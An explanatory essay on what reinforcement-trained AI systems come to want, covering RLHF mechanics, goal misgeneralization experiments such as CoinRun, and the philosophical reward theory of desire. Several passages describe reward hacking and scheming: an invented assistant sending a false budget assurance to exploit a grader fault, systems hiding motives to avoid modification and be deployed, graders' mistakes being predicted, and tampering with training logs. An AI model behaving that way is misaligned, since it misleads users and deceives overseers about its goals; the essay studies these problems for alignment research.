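# What a reward-trained AI system wants: the rewarded outcome, a proxy for it, or reward itself

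## Reward, desire and the possible objects of a trained desire

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies apply it to language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, after those models have learned to predict text. This training gives the system habits, and perhaps wants. An assistant that earned high scores for helpful replies may want to help people, but it might instead want to write the kind of reply that raters like, to have the rater's approval, or to get the score itself. Any of these wants could have produced the same scores, but they could lead to quite different behaviour when circumstances change.

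Whether a machine can want anything is a separate dispute. One can leave it open and still ask what a reward-trained system wants, if it wants anything.

### Policies, rewards and updates

Training changes the system's policy, a rule that takes in a situation and outputs an action or, more often, a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a large neural network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with a much simpler example, a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the room's temperature, and the two possible actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings widely. Over many trials, an algorithm makes small changes to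 the policy, called updates, so that actions that led to reward become more likely in the situations where they led to it. Eventually the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

In mathematical terms, training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula defines the goal of the search, but not the goal of the finished policy, if it has one. For example, the thermostat's finished rule (heater on below 70°F, otherwise off) involves temperature and a heater, but not reward.

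For a language model the set-up is usually simpler. The situation is a prompt, the action is the whole reply, and a single reward arrives for the reply as a whole. Developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

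where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is a reminder that a language model comes to reinforcement learning with a great many habits already, most of them learned from human writing. Reward reshapes those habits, so whatever such a model ends up wanting, reward need not be the only source of it.

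OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and the company then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings take into account whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The reward for a commercial assistant is therefore a mixture of signals, with weights that the company chooses and can revise from one version to the next.

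### Where the number comes from

People often use "reward signal", "reward function", "reward model" and "grader" interchangeably. The reward signal is the number that the training algorithm receives for a particular reply. In the standard set-up, the algorithm uses this number to change the policy's weights, the adjustable quantities inside the network, but the policy does not receive it as an input. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to every possible reply, including those the policy never writes. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which replies people prefer and then used as a reward function. "Grader" is the broadest term and covers anything that scores replies, such as a human rater, a reward model or a set of automatic tests.

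Developers train on human ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. OpenAI's recipe for its 2022 model InstructGPT became the standard one, and Lambert describes it in three steps. First, the model learns to imitate roughly ten thousand example answers, mostly written by people. Second, raters compare replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices (InstructGPT's used 33,000 prompts). Third, the policy writes replies to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy. This last step doesn't require human raters, because the reward model's scores are predictions of their approval.

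The usual reward model assumes that a rater who compares replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ will prefer $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

How well the reward model fits the raters' choices depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a thousand to every score leaves the fit unchanged. This makes "a high reward" an odder thing to want than it sounds, because the raters' choices don't set a zero point against which a reward could count as high.

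Developers can do without raters when a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, contrasts preference tuning, which trains a model against a learned judge, with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains it against a program. The program might compare the model's answer with the known answer to a maths problem, or it might be a unit test, which runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. Flattery cannot change the result of a unit test, but the test is still a stand-in for what the developers want. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing the public tests for a coding problem is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. A failure is evidence that the code is wrong, but a pass shows only that the code avoided the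 errors someone had thought to test for, so code that does not work still gets full marks if it passes every test.

Many developers now combine the two methods. Lambert describes how DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 finished its training with a round that mixed automatically checked reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Such a policy's behaviour toward the two kinds of grader may not come from the same want, if it comes from a want at all.

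### Desires and what satisfies them

A desire is a state of mind that goes along with certain tendencies to act, feel and think. Philosophers disagree about what makes this state a desire, and variously explain it in terms of dispositions to act, pleasure, things seeming good, attention or a kind of learning. Most agree that a desire is for some state of affairs, called its content, and that the desire is satisfied if that state of affairs obtains.

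The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates this with Nora, who wants tea. She might possess a cup of tea without drinking it, or she might drink one, and either could happen soon or someday. If she wants to drink a cup soon, a cup that goes cold on the counter leaves her desire unsatisfied, even though she got tea in a sense. Even this description of her desire may not be specific enough, because Nora could fairly protest that she hadn't got what she wanted if the tea contained arsenic.

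"Reward" is ambiguous. A system that "wants reward" might want a high number for the reply it is writing now, high numbers for as long as it runs, or the good opinion that the number records. These are different desires because different outcomes would satisfy them. "Helping the user" is ambiguous too, since someone can get what they asked for and be worse off.

Beliefs have contents too, but a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, while a desire that doesn't match it is only unsatisfied. Whoever has the desire may try to change the world to fit it. Actions depend on both beliefs and desires, which makes it hard to infer desires from behaviour. An assistant that praises a bad essay may want to please, or it may want to help and wrongly believe that praise helps.

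A desire is intrinsic if it is for something at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if it is for something only as a means. A person can want the same thing for both reasons. A father may want his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because worrying would keep him awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third kind, realizer desires. If an assistant wants to be helpful and therefore wants to correct a user's arithmetic, its desire to correct the arithmetic is a realizer desire, because the correction is itself an instance of helping rather than a step toward it.

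Reinforcement learning has a distinction that resembles the one between intrinsic and instrumental desire. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers of mind, contrasts reward with expected value, the total reward that one can expect to follow from a situation or an action. Drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. It does not follow that a trained system wants for its own sake whatever the reward function rewards, and wants everything else as a means. The reward function is the designer's, and training might produce a policy that grinds beans for the sake of grinding them.

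According to the reward hypothesis, we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of a reward signal. Haas presents it as a basic part of the framework, while Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not settle what a trained network wants, although its wording can suggest that the network wants reward. The hypothesis is about how goals can be expressed, and an engineer who expresses "keep the room at 70°F" as a reward function wants a warm room. Haas also notes that reward in machine learning is the researcher's means of communicating what the system should achieve. A policy that adopted the goal the researcher meant to communicate would want the warm room, but the hypothesis does not predict whether training will produce that policy or one that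 wants the signal.

### Five candidates in causal order

When an assistant trained on people's ratings sends a reply, a chain of effects follows, and the assistant might want any of them.

1. The user gets real help. This is the rewarded outcome, the state of affairs that the developers set the reward up to pay for.
2. The reply has features that raters like, such as a confident tone, a tidy layout or agreement with the user. These are proxy features. They went along with reward in training but are distinct from help.
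3. The rater approves of the reply.
4. The reward number is high.
5. Training reinforces the policy and the developers keep it, so that it goes on to act in deployment, when people use the finished system.

The causal order forks at the start. The reply's features affect both the user, whom the reply may or may not help, and the rater, who reads it and forms an opinion. Raters often score a reply before anyone has tried its advice, and may never learn how it turned out. In those cases, real help and approval go together because the same features tend to produce both, not because help causes approval. Approval then raises the score, and the score strengthens the policy.

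*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a fuller graph of this kind, for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. It defines an "X-seeker", where X is a point on the graph, as a system that favours actions it believes will lead to X. This definition describes a pattern in the system's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, and it doesn't require any part of the network to look like a belief or a desire. In the graph of the follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, each point is a possible real-world consequence of the system's actions. The candidates are therefore concrete enough that one can ask whether each came about.

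Even so, some of the five need dividing further. The number in the training logs normally matches the number the algorithm uses for the update, but the two are separate. A system that wanted high numbers in the logs could get them by editing the logs, but the edit would not reinforce its behavior. Wireheading means acting on the signal or its machinery instead of the outcome the signal should measure. Approval also divides into what an actual person thinks and what a reward model predicts a person would think.

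A system may want any of these candidates for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They deliberately leave open whether the model values the grader's approval for itself or pursues it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. The chain of effects also continues beyond the fifth candidate, since a policy that the developers keep can have further effects. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls a system a "schemer" if it wants one of those further effects. The essay's example is a system that wants a large number of paperclips in the long run and wants to be kept only as a means to that.

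A system might also have several of these wants at once, or different ones in different settings, such as coding and conversation. The list is not complete. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a published scenario about the near future of AI, lists several hypotheses about what an imagined advanced system might want. One is to score highly on the training metric. Others involve goals that merely correlated with reward during training, such as knowledge, power and resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. Knowledge, power and resources would count as proxies here, though they are properties of the system's situation and not of its replies.

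### Five replies

The following case is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. A woman who runs a small charity asks an assistant to check the total in a grant budget. She has counted one cost twice. A person rates the assistant's reply directly, from 0 to 10, and software passes the rating on to the training algorithm. The assistant has five replies to choose from:

- A finds the cost that she counted twice, gives the right total and explains the slip courteously.
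- B gives the right total, brusquely and with hardly any explanation.
- C warns in a muddled paragraph that something looks off, without finding what.
- D misreads the request and consists of a few broken sentences about something else.
- E assures her, in warm and well-organised prose, that the budget is correct, and ends with an odd string of characters. Because of a fault in the software, that string produces a score of 10 whatever the rater enters.

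The rater of reply E redoes the sum, sees that the assurance is false and enters a 3, but the software records a 10. Before the update, a routine audit catches the mismatch and the developers drop the episode from training, so E neither strengthens nor weakens the policy. In the last column of the table, 5 means no change, higher numbers mean strengthening and lower numbers mean weakening.

| Reply | Help to the user | Features raters like | Rater's approval | Reward number | Policy reinforced and kept |
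|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Replies A to D rank in the same order in every column. Even if the assistant chose A from those four every time for years, an observer could not tell from those choices which column it cares about. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) states more generally that, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour whether it wants a good verdict from the grader or the goal the developers intended.

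Reply E has a different rank in every column. Suppose the assistant knows everything in the story above, including the software fault and the audit, and its better options disappear one at a time.

If the system wants the user to get help, it never sends E. It prefers even D, which leaves her where she was, because E would lead her to submit a wrong budget. If it wants the features that raters like, it sends A when it can, but without A it picks E over B, because E's false assurance is better written than B's brusque truth. If it wants the rater's approval, it sends E only when the alternative is D. If it wants the reward number, it sends E even when A is available. If it wants training to reinforce the policy and the developers to keep it, it sends A or B when either is available and otherwise E, because E leaves the policy unchanged, while C or D would weaken it.

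When all five replies are available, only the system that wants the number can be identified by its choice, because the others all send A. To tell those apart, we would have to see them choose between E and B, E and C, and E and D, and those choices might never come up in ordinary use of the assistant.

The predictions also depend heavily on what the assistant believes. If it wants the number but has not noticed the software fault, it sends A. If it wants to be kept and does not expect an audit, it may well send E, since a score of 10 would normally strengthen the policy more than a 9. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a test that depends on such beliefs. Developers credibly offer high reward for some harmful or useless behaviour. A system that wants reward accepts, even though it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency before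 deployment. A system that wants influence in deployment declines, to keep its motives hidden.

No choice in the table shows whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The paperclip system would make every choice in the last column. An assistant that cared only about users might do the same, if it thought that staying in service would let it help many more users than it would harm by misleading this one.

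Most assistants will never consider a reply quite like E while knowing all the facts. Two developers may look at such an assistant's record of good replies and good scores, agree about everything it has done so far, and still disagree about whether it wants to help people or wants approval. What could make one of these descriptions correct?

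## Why training reward does not single out one object

Training rewards alone cannot determine whether a system wants the rewarded outcome, a proxy for it, or reward itself. A reward depends on what the system does in a situation, whatever its motive. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, systems with those goals earn the same rewards.

### The exact argument

Let $\pi_G$ be a policy that pursues goal $G$, let $\pi_H$ be a policy that pursues goal $H$, and let $S$ be the set of situations that come up in training. Suppose that the two policies act alike in all of these situations, so that $\pi_G(s)=\pi_H(s)$ for every $s$ in $S$. Then, for any reward function $r$,

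$$r(s,\pi_G(s))=r(s,\pi_H(s))\quad\text{for every } s\in S.$$

This holds for any reward function, so a better one would not help distinguish $G$ from $H$. Only a new situation in which they lead to different actions could do that.

Several actions are often equally good for a goal, so Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same set of best policies under all the conditions used in training. They prove that if a training method could produce any of these policies, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal once conditions change.

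*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who wants an assistant that books flights as she would. The assistant describes each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights on these features that predict her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. She once chose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. With her weights, these flights score −10, −12 and −13. With weights of 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights, they score 9, 1 and 3, so the predicted choice is the same. These wrong weights also predict the only other choice the assistant has seen. But if the options were a non-stop day flight at 4 and a non-stop night flight at 8, Alice would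 take the day flight and an assistant with the wrong weights would book the night flight.

The argument does not show that training is equally likely to produce either goal. Networks learn some patterns more easily than others, and their random starting weights also affect what they learn. When the rewards do not distinguish between the two goals, factors like these determine which one the network learns, and they may be quirks of the network that nobody chose with goals in mind.

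### Goals that disagree only rarely

If the goals lead to different behaviour in even one training situation, the reward there can favour one of them. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often this happens and how thoroughly the algorithm searches.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy reduces reward. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below that of the best policy. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can end with any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can end with one that pursues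 the proxy whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$.

They also measured how often training must separate the goal from its proxy for the system to learn the goal. In one game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mice headed for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, the cheese was usually on a dish, and it was enough for about 1% of the training mazes to have the cheese off the dish. No single threshold holds even for tasks this similar.

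One remedy is to choose training mazes adversarially, favouring those in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the mouse runs to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, more and more of its training mazes will have the cheese elsewhere. This worked when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the original mazes. But the method assumes that the reward is correct in situations where pursuing the two goals leads to different behaviour. A correct reward is easy to provide in a game because the program tracks the cheese's location.

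### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

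The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what the reward was for.

The agent still picks up many coins, which can make it look as if it is seeking them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a crude program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

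Very little variation in the coin's position during training was enough to change the result. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere.

It is hard to maintain that the original agent wanted the coin. Expecting to find the coin on the right would not explain why Armstrong and colleagues' agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Perhaps it did not recognise a coin away from the wall, but Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, offer some evidence for a more basic failure. They trained helper programs to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. A helper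 that saw the screen asked for the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the agent's internal summary of the screen asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's internal state did not register the coin, in which case the agent is unlikely to have wanted it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since ledges may have been a good enough cue for the helper.

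The agent's behavior in the moved-coin test fits both a desire to go right and a desire to reach the end wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

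The moved-coin experiment does not rule out that the agent wanted the score. An agent that wanted points and believed that running right earned them would behave the same way, and it would see nothing on the screen to correct that belief. A better test would show the agent its score and change what earns it. Shah and colleagues report a similar experiment, in which an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. They then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent received its past reward as an input, but it kept following the new partner while its score fell further below zero. That counts against wanting the score, unless the agent had never learned to use that input.

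Recent work has moved from documenting single failures to predicting which goal a course of training will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. When the agents then chose between pairs of objects, shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite bias in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of 102 trials). In neither case did the training reward favour shape or colour.

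### Paying for means as well as ends

In CoinRun the reward function was right, but it fitted other goals too. Often the reward function itself is wrong, because it rewards steps towards an outcome as well as the outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

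They then show how much harm a small confusion of this kind can do. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has only a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is $-1$. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and leads back to the common state. The person wants the agent to keep cycling through all three states.

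Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the designer's reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1. Under that function, a circuit earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The policy with the highest reward therefore stays there permanently. By the person's own standard, it earns −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

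More generally, let $V$ be the value of a state, roughly the future reward that one can expect from it. Ignoring differences of scale, a reward function that confuses means with ends has the form

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V,$$

where $r$ is what the person cares about for its own sake and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the best policy by the standard of $\hat r$ gets stuck in this way if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

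Reward models can acquire this confusion from human judgments. People who compare two short stretches of behaviour naturally consider where each is heading, but the usual method assumes that they consider only what each has achieved so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take full account of where each one leads, the reward model learns $V$ instead of $r$, apart from a constant. They find something similar in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

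The proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example, but it suggests two warning signs, which are that the goal is hard to revisit and that a worthless step on the way to it is easy to repeat. A therapy assistant's task might have both. Curing a patient ends the treatment, but the assistant can earn reward every day for getting the patient to resist a compulsion for one more minute.

If such an assistant came to want those short abstentions for their own sake, it would want exactly what the reward function rewarded, though not the outcome the function was meant to reward. Agents can also come to pursue a means to reward that earns none itself. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its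 way to collect every key, including those it had no use for.

### Three ways for a content to be open

Three separate claims each need their own evidence: that we don't know what the system wants, that there is no fact about what it wants, and that it wants different things in different contexts. The underdetermination argument doesn't establish any of them, because it is about what the rewards favour.

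To find out whether there is a fact about what the system wants that we merely don't know, we can look inside the system or find a situation in which the candidates would lead to different actions. Nobody could have told from the CoinRun training record whether the agent was after the coin, but moving the coin showed that it wasn't, so there was a fact to discover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats an agent's whole model of the world, including what the agent believes is rewarded, as something that its behaviour only partly reveals. A long series of behavioural tests can therefore leave us ignorant even if there is a fact to find.

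Indeterminacy is a much stronger claim. It requires that no relevant fact, including what the system would do in situations that never arise, favors one candidate over another. Some cases of this are harmless. For example, doubling every number in a reward function leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so there may well be no fact about whether an agent pursues the original or the doubled version. The choice between rival descriptions of the CoinRun agent was not indeterminate in this way, because they implied different behavior if someone moved the coin.

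*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues for something closer to real indeterminacy. Its experimenters trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment seems too weak to support this conclusion, because running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. The result shows only that this way of reading weights fails.

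What counts as relevant also depends on one's theory of content. Philosophers dispute whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small dark moving things, and under some theories both answers may remain equally good however much we learn about frogs.

If a system reliably pursued one thing in one context and something else in another, with the same options and relevant beliefs in both, that would be evidence that it wants different things in different contexts. Brown and Young tested for a related kind of consistency by giving each object a single score for each agent. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would reach more often. This suggests that the agents had fairly unified preferences, at least in simple mazes.

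Language models may be less unified. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies, some of which behave differently in different contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens the components that earn high reward on the training tasks. A component that helps users only on tasks that look like training will earn as much reward in training as one that helps everywhere. If such a component came to dominate, the question of whether the model wants to help could have a definite answer in each context, yes in some and no in others.

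### Why varied training cannot separate help from approval

Varying the position of the coin worked because the game rewarded reaching the coin wherever it was. Similarly, more varied training can distinguish between many of the things an assistant might want. An assistant that wants to agree with users, sound confident or lay out its replies neatly will lose reward when doing so makes a reply worse and the grader notices.

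The method stops working when the remaining candidates are real help and the graders' approval, and the assistant can predict that approval accurately. Suppose the graders who score answers about grant budgets check every sum and never make a mistake. The developers can add tax returns, payrolls and computer code to training, but as long as the graders judge all of them correctly, an assistant that wants to help and one that wants approval will earn the same reward.

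To separate an assistant that wants to answer truthfully from one that wants approval, developers need a case that fools the grader. But in that case the grader rewards the answer it mistakenly believes, so the assistant that wants approval gets the reward. Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both halves of this problem for question-answering systems. They compare an honest system, which reports what it believes, with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator would think true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. In their example, a program that judges whether code is correct may learn to predict an engineer's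 labels, even if the engineer labels every training example correctly. It will then approve code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Better graders reduce the ambiguity because they less often approve of unhelpful behavior or reject helpful behavior. But giving a grader more information doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the system could still be predicting what the better-informed grader would approve of.

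The result for a perfect evaluator assumes that the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform equally well. Real training may do so, since honest reporting might be easier or harder to learn than a detailed model of the grader, and the theorem does not establish which. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it might not apply to feedback based on a system's internal workings. Another option is to leave the rewards alone and change what the system believes about its grader, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with some of OpenAI's language models. An assistant that only wants to help should then keep giving the right total, even if it believes that the grader prefers a wrong one.

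## What the reward theory of desire says is desired

A theory of desire might settle what a system wants when its rewards and behaviour don't, because it would specify which facts determine what a desire is for. The reward theory of desire is a natural one to try first. Although it defines desire in terms of reward learning, it doesn't imply that reward-trained systems want reward, and it seems to imply that many trained policies want nothing.

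### From a rat's lever to Juan's dance

The theory grew out of *Explaining Behavior* (1988), in which Fred Dretske asks what is left for reasons to explain if nerves and muscles already explain every movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his answer with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. At first, seeing the light does not make the rat press, but it does after pressing has been rewarded enough times. The light now triggers the press, and the rat's training explains why the light leads to pressing rather than to something else. Dretske calls the light a triggering cause and the training a structuring cause.

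As Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identifies a pure desire for a stimulus R with a tendency to form links between internal indicators and movements. If a movement results in R while an indicator is active, the indicator comes to cause that movement. The desire therefore helps explain why the indicator causes the movement. On this view, the rat wants food because food builds such links in it.

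Timothy Schroeder developed this idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, to desire that P is to use representations of P to drive reward-based learning. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) describes desiring P as constituting P as a reward. P becomes a reward for someone because their reward system responds to representations of P in a way that promotes learning.

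Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner, whose case Pober (2024) sets out in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. The learning goes as follows:

1. Juan sees his partner approach, and this causes him to step back.
2. She smiles, and he sees the smile.
3. His reward system registers how much reward he is receiving and compares it with how much it had predicted.
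4. The difference is the learning signal, $\delta = r_{\text{received}} - r_{\text{expected}}$.
5. If $\delta$ is positive, the sight of her approach becomes more likely to make him step back. If it is zero, nothing changes, and if it is negative, the tendency weakens.

Suppose the smile counts for 4 and Juan's reward system had predicted 1, so the signal is 3. After months of lessons the system predicts 4, and the same smile produces a signal of 0. Juan still wants the smile, because seeing it still adds 4 to the calculation, and without it the signal would have been −4. Schroeder therefore identifies a desire with the way the reward system is organised, which persists while Juan is asleep, rather than with a burst of learning. Atheist Ethicist's *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018), a blog post that quotes *In Praise of Desire* at length, includes the matching account of strength,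 in which a desire is strong if the representation of its object contributes a lot to the overall signal.

Pober suggests that Juan intrinsically desires something the smile signifies, such as his partner's approval, and has only a realizer desire for the smile itself.

### Constituting a reward and desiring reward

Arpaly and Schroeder use "reward" for the thing that sets off the learning, such as the smile, while in machine learning the word means the number that the training algorithm receives. In the first sense, Juan trivially wants rewards, since whatever he intrinsically desires is a reward for him. It is a much stronger claim that he wants the learning signal, or a high value of $r$. Juan's brain constitutes the smile as a reward by responding to it in a certain way, but to want the signal or the number, he would need a further desire with that as its content.

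The inference from the theory to this conclusion is short:

1. A system desires P for its own sake if and only if its representations of P drive its reward learning.
2. A representation can drive reward learning without being a representation of the reward signal.
3. So a system can desire something without desiring the signal, and it desires the signal for its own sake only if representations of the signal also drive its learning.

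The second premise is hard to deny, because people learned from smiles long before anyone had heard of dopamine, the chemical that carries the learning signal in Schroeder's account of the brain. The "only if" in the conclusion is the first premise with the signal substituted for P. The argument therefore depends entirely on the first premise, which is the theory itself.

The conclusion leaves open that some systems do desire the signal. Suppose Juan wears a meter that displays his learning signals. High readings accompany smiles, and the sight of a high reading might begin to drive his learning too. Whether he would then want high readings for their own sake depends partly on a further condition, mentioned in a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A representation amounts to an intrinsic desire only if it could go on producing reward signals without its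 continued association with representations of other things. So we could rig the meter to give high readings at random and see whether they still reinforce what Juan does. If they soon stop reinforcing it, they were only a cue for smiles.

Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies the theory to a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and reaches a different conclusion. Like the CoinRun agent, the program has a critic, and its learning signal is $\delta = r - V$, where $V$ is the critic's prediction of the reward. Because a higher $r$ makes the program more likely to repeat its action, Tan concludes that the program constitutes $r$ as a reward. But this shows only that $r$ contributes to learning, while the first premise requires that a representation *of* $r$ does, and $r$ is the reward received, not a representation of it. Pober reports that Schroeder holds a parallel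 view about brains, on which the part of the reward system that registers received reward can't misrepresent how much reward the organism is getting, because getting the reward consists in that part's activity. If the program desires anything, an upright pole is a better candidate than $r$. Tan's own account of desiring a reward fits this better, since it treats that desire as second-order, a desire to have some desire or other satisfied.

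One can also separate the reward signal from the thing desired without accepting the reward theory. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares reward signals to the signals the eye sends to the brain. Those signals change our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the eye. Reward signals might likewise be evidence about what is valuable. De Font-Reaulx offers this as an account of natural minds, and accepts that in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning a single number is used both to train the agent and to define what it should maximise.

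### Whose representations drive the learning

Juan learns from the smile only if he notices it. If he is looking at his feet and has no other sign of his partner's approval, his reward system has nothing to respond to. In the CoinRun agent's training, by contrast, the game's program awarded the points whenever the character touched the coin, whether or not the agent's network represented the coin.

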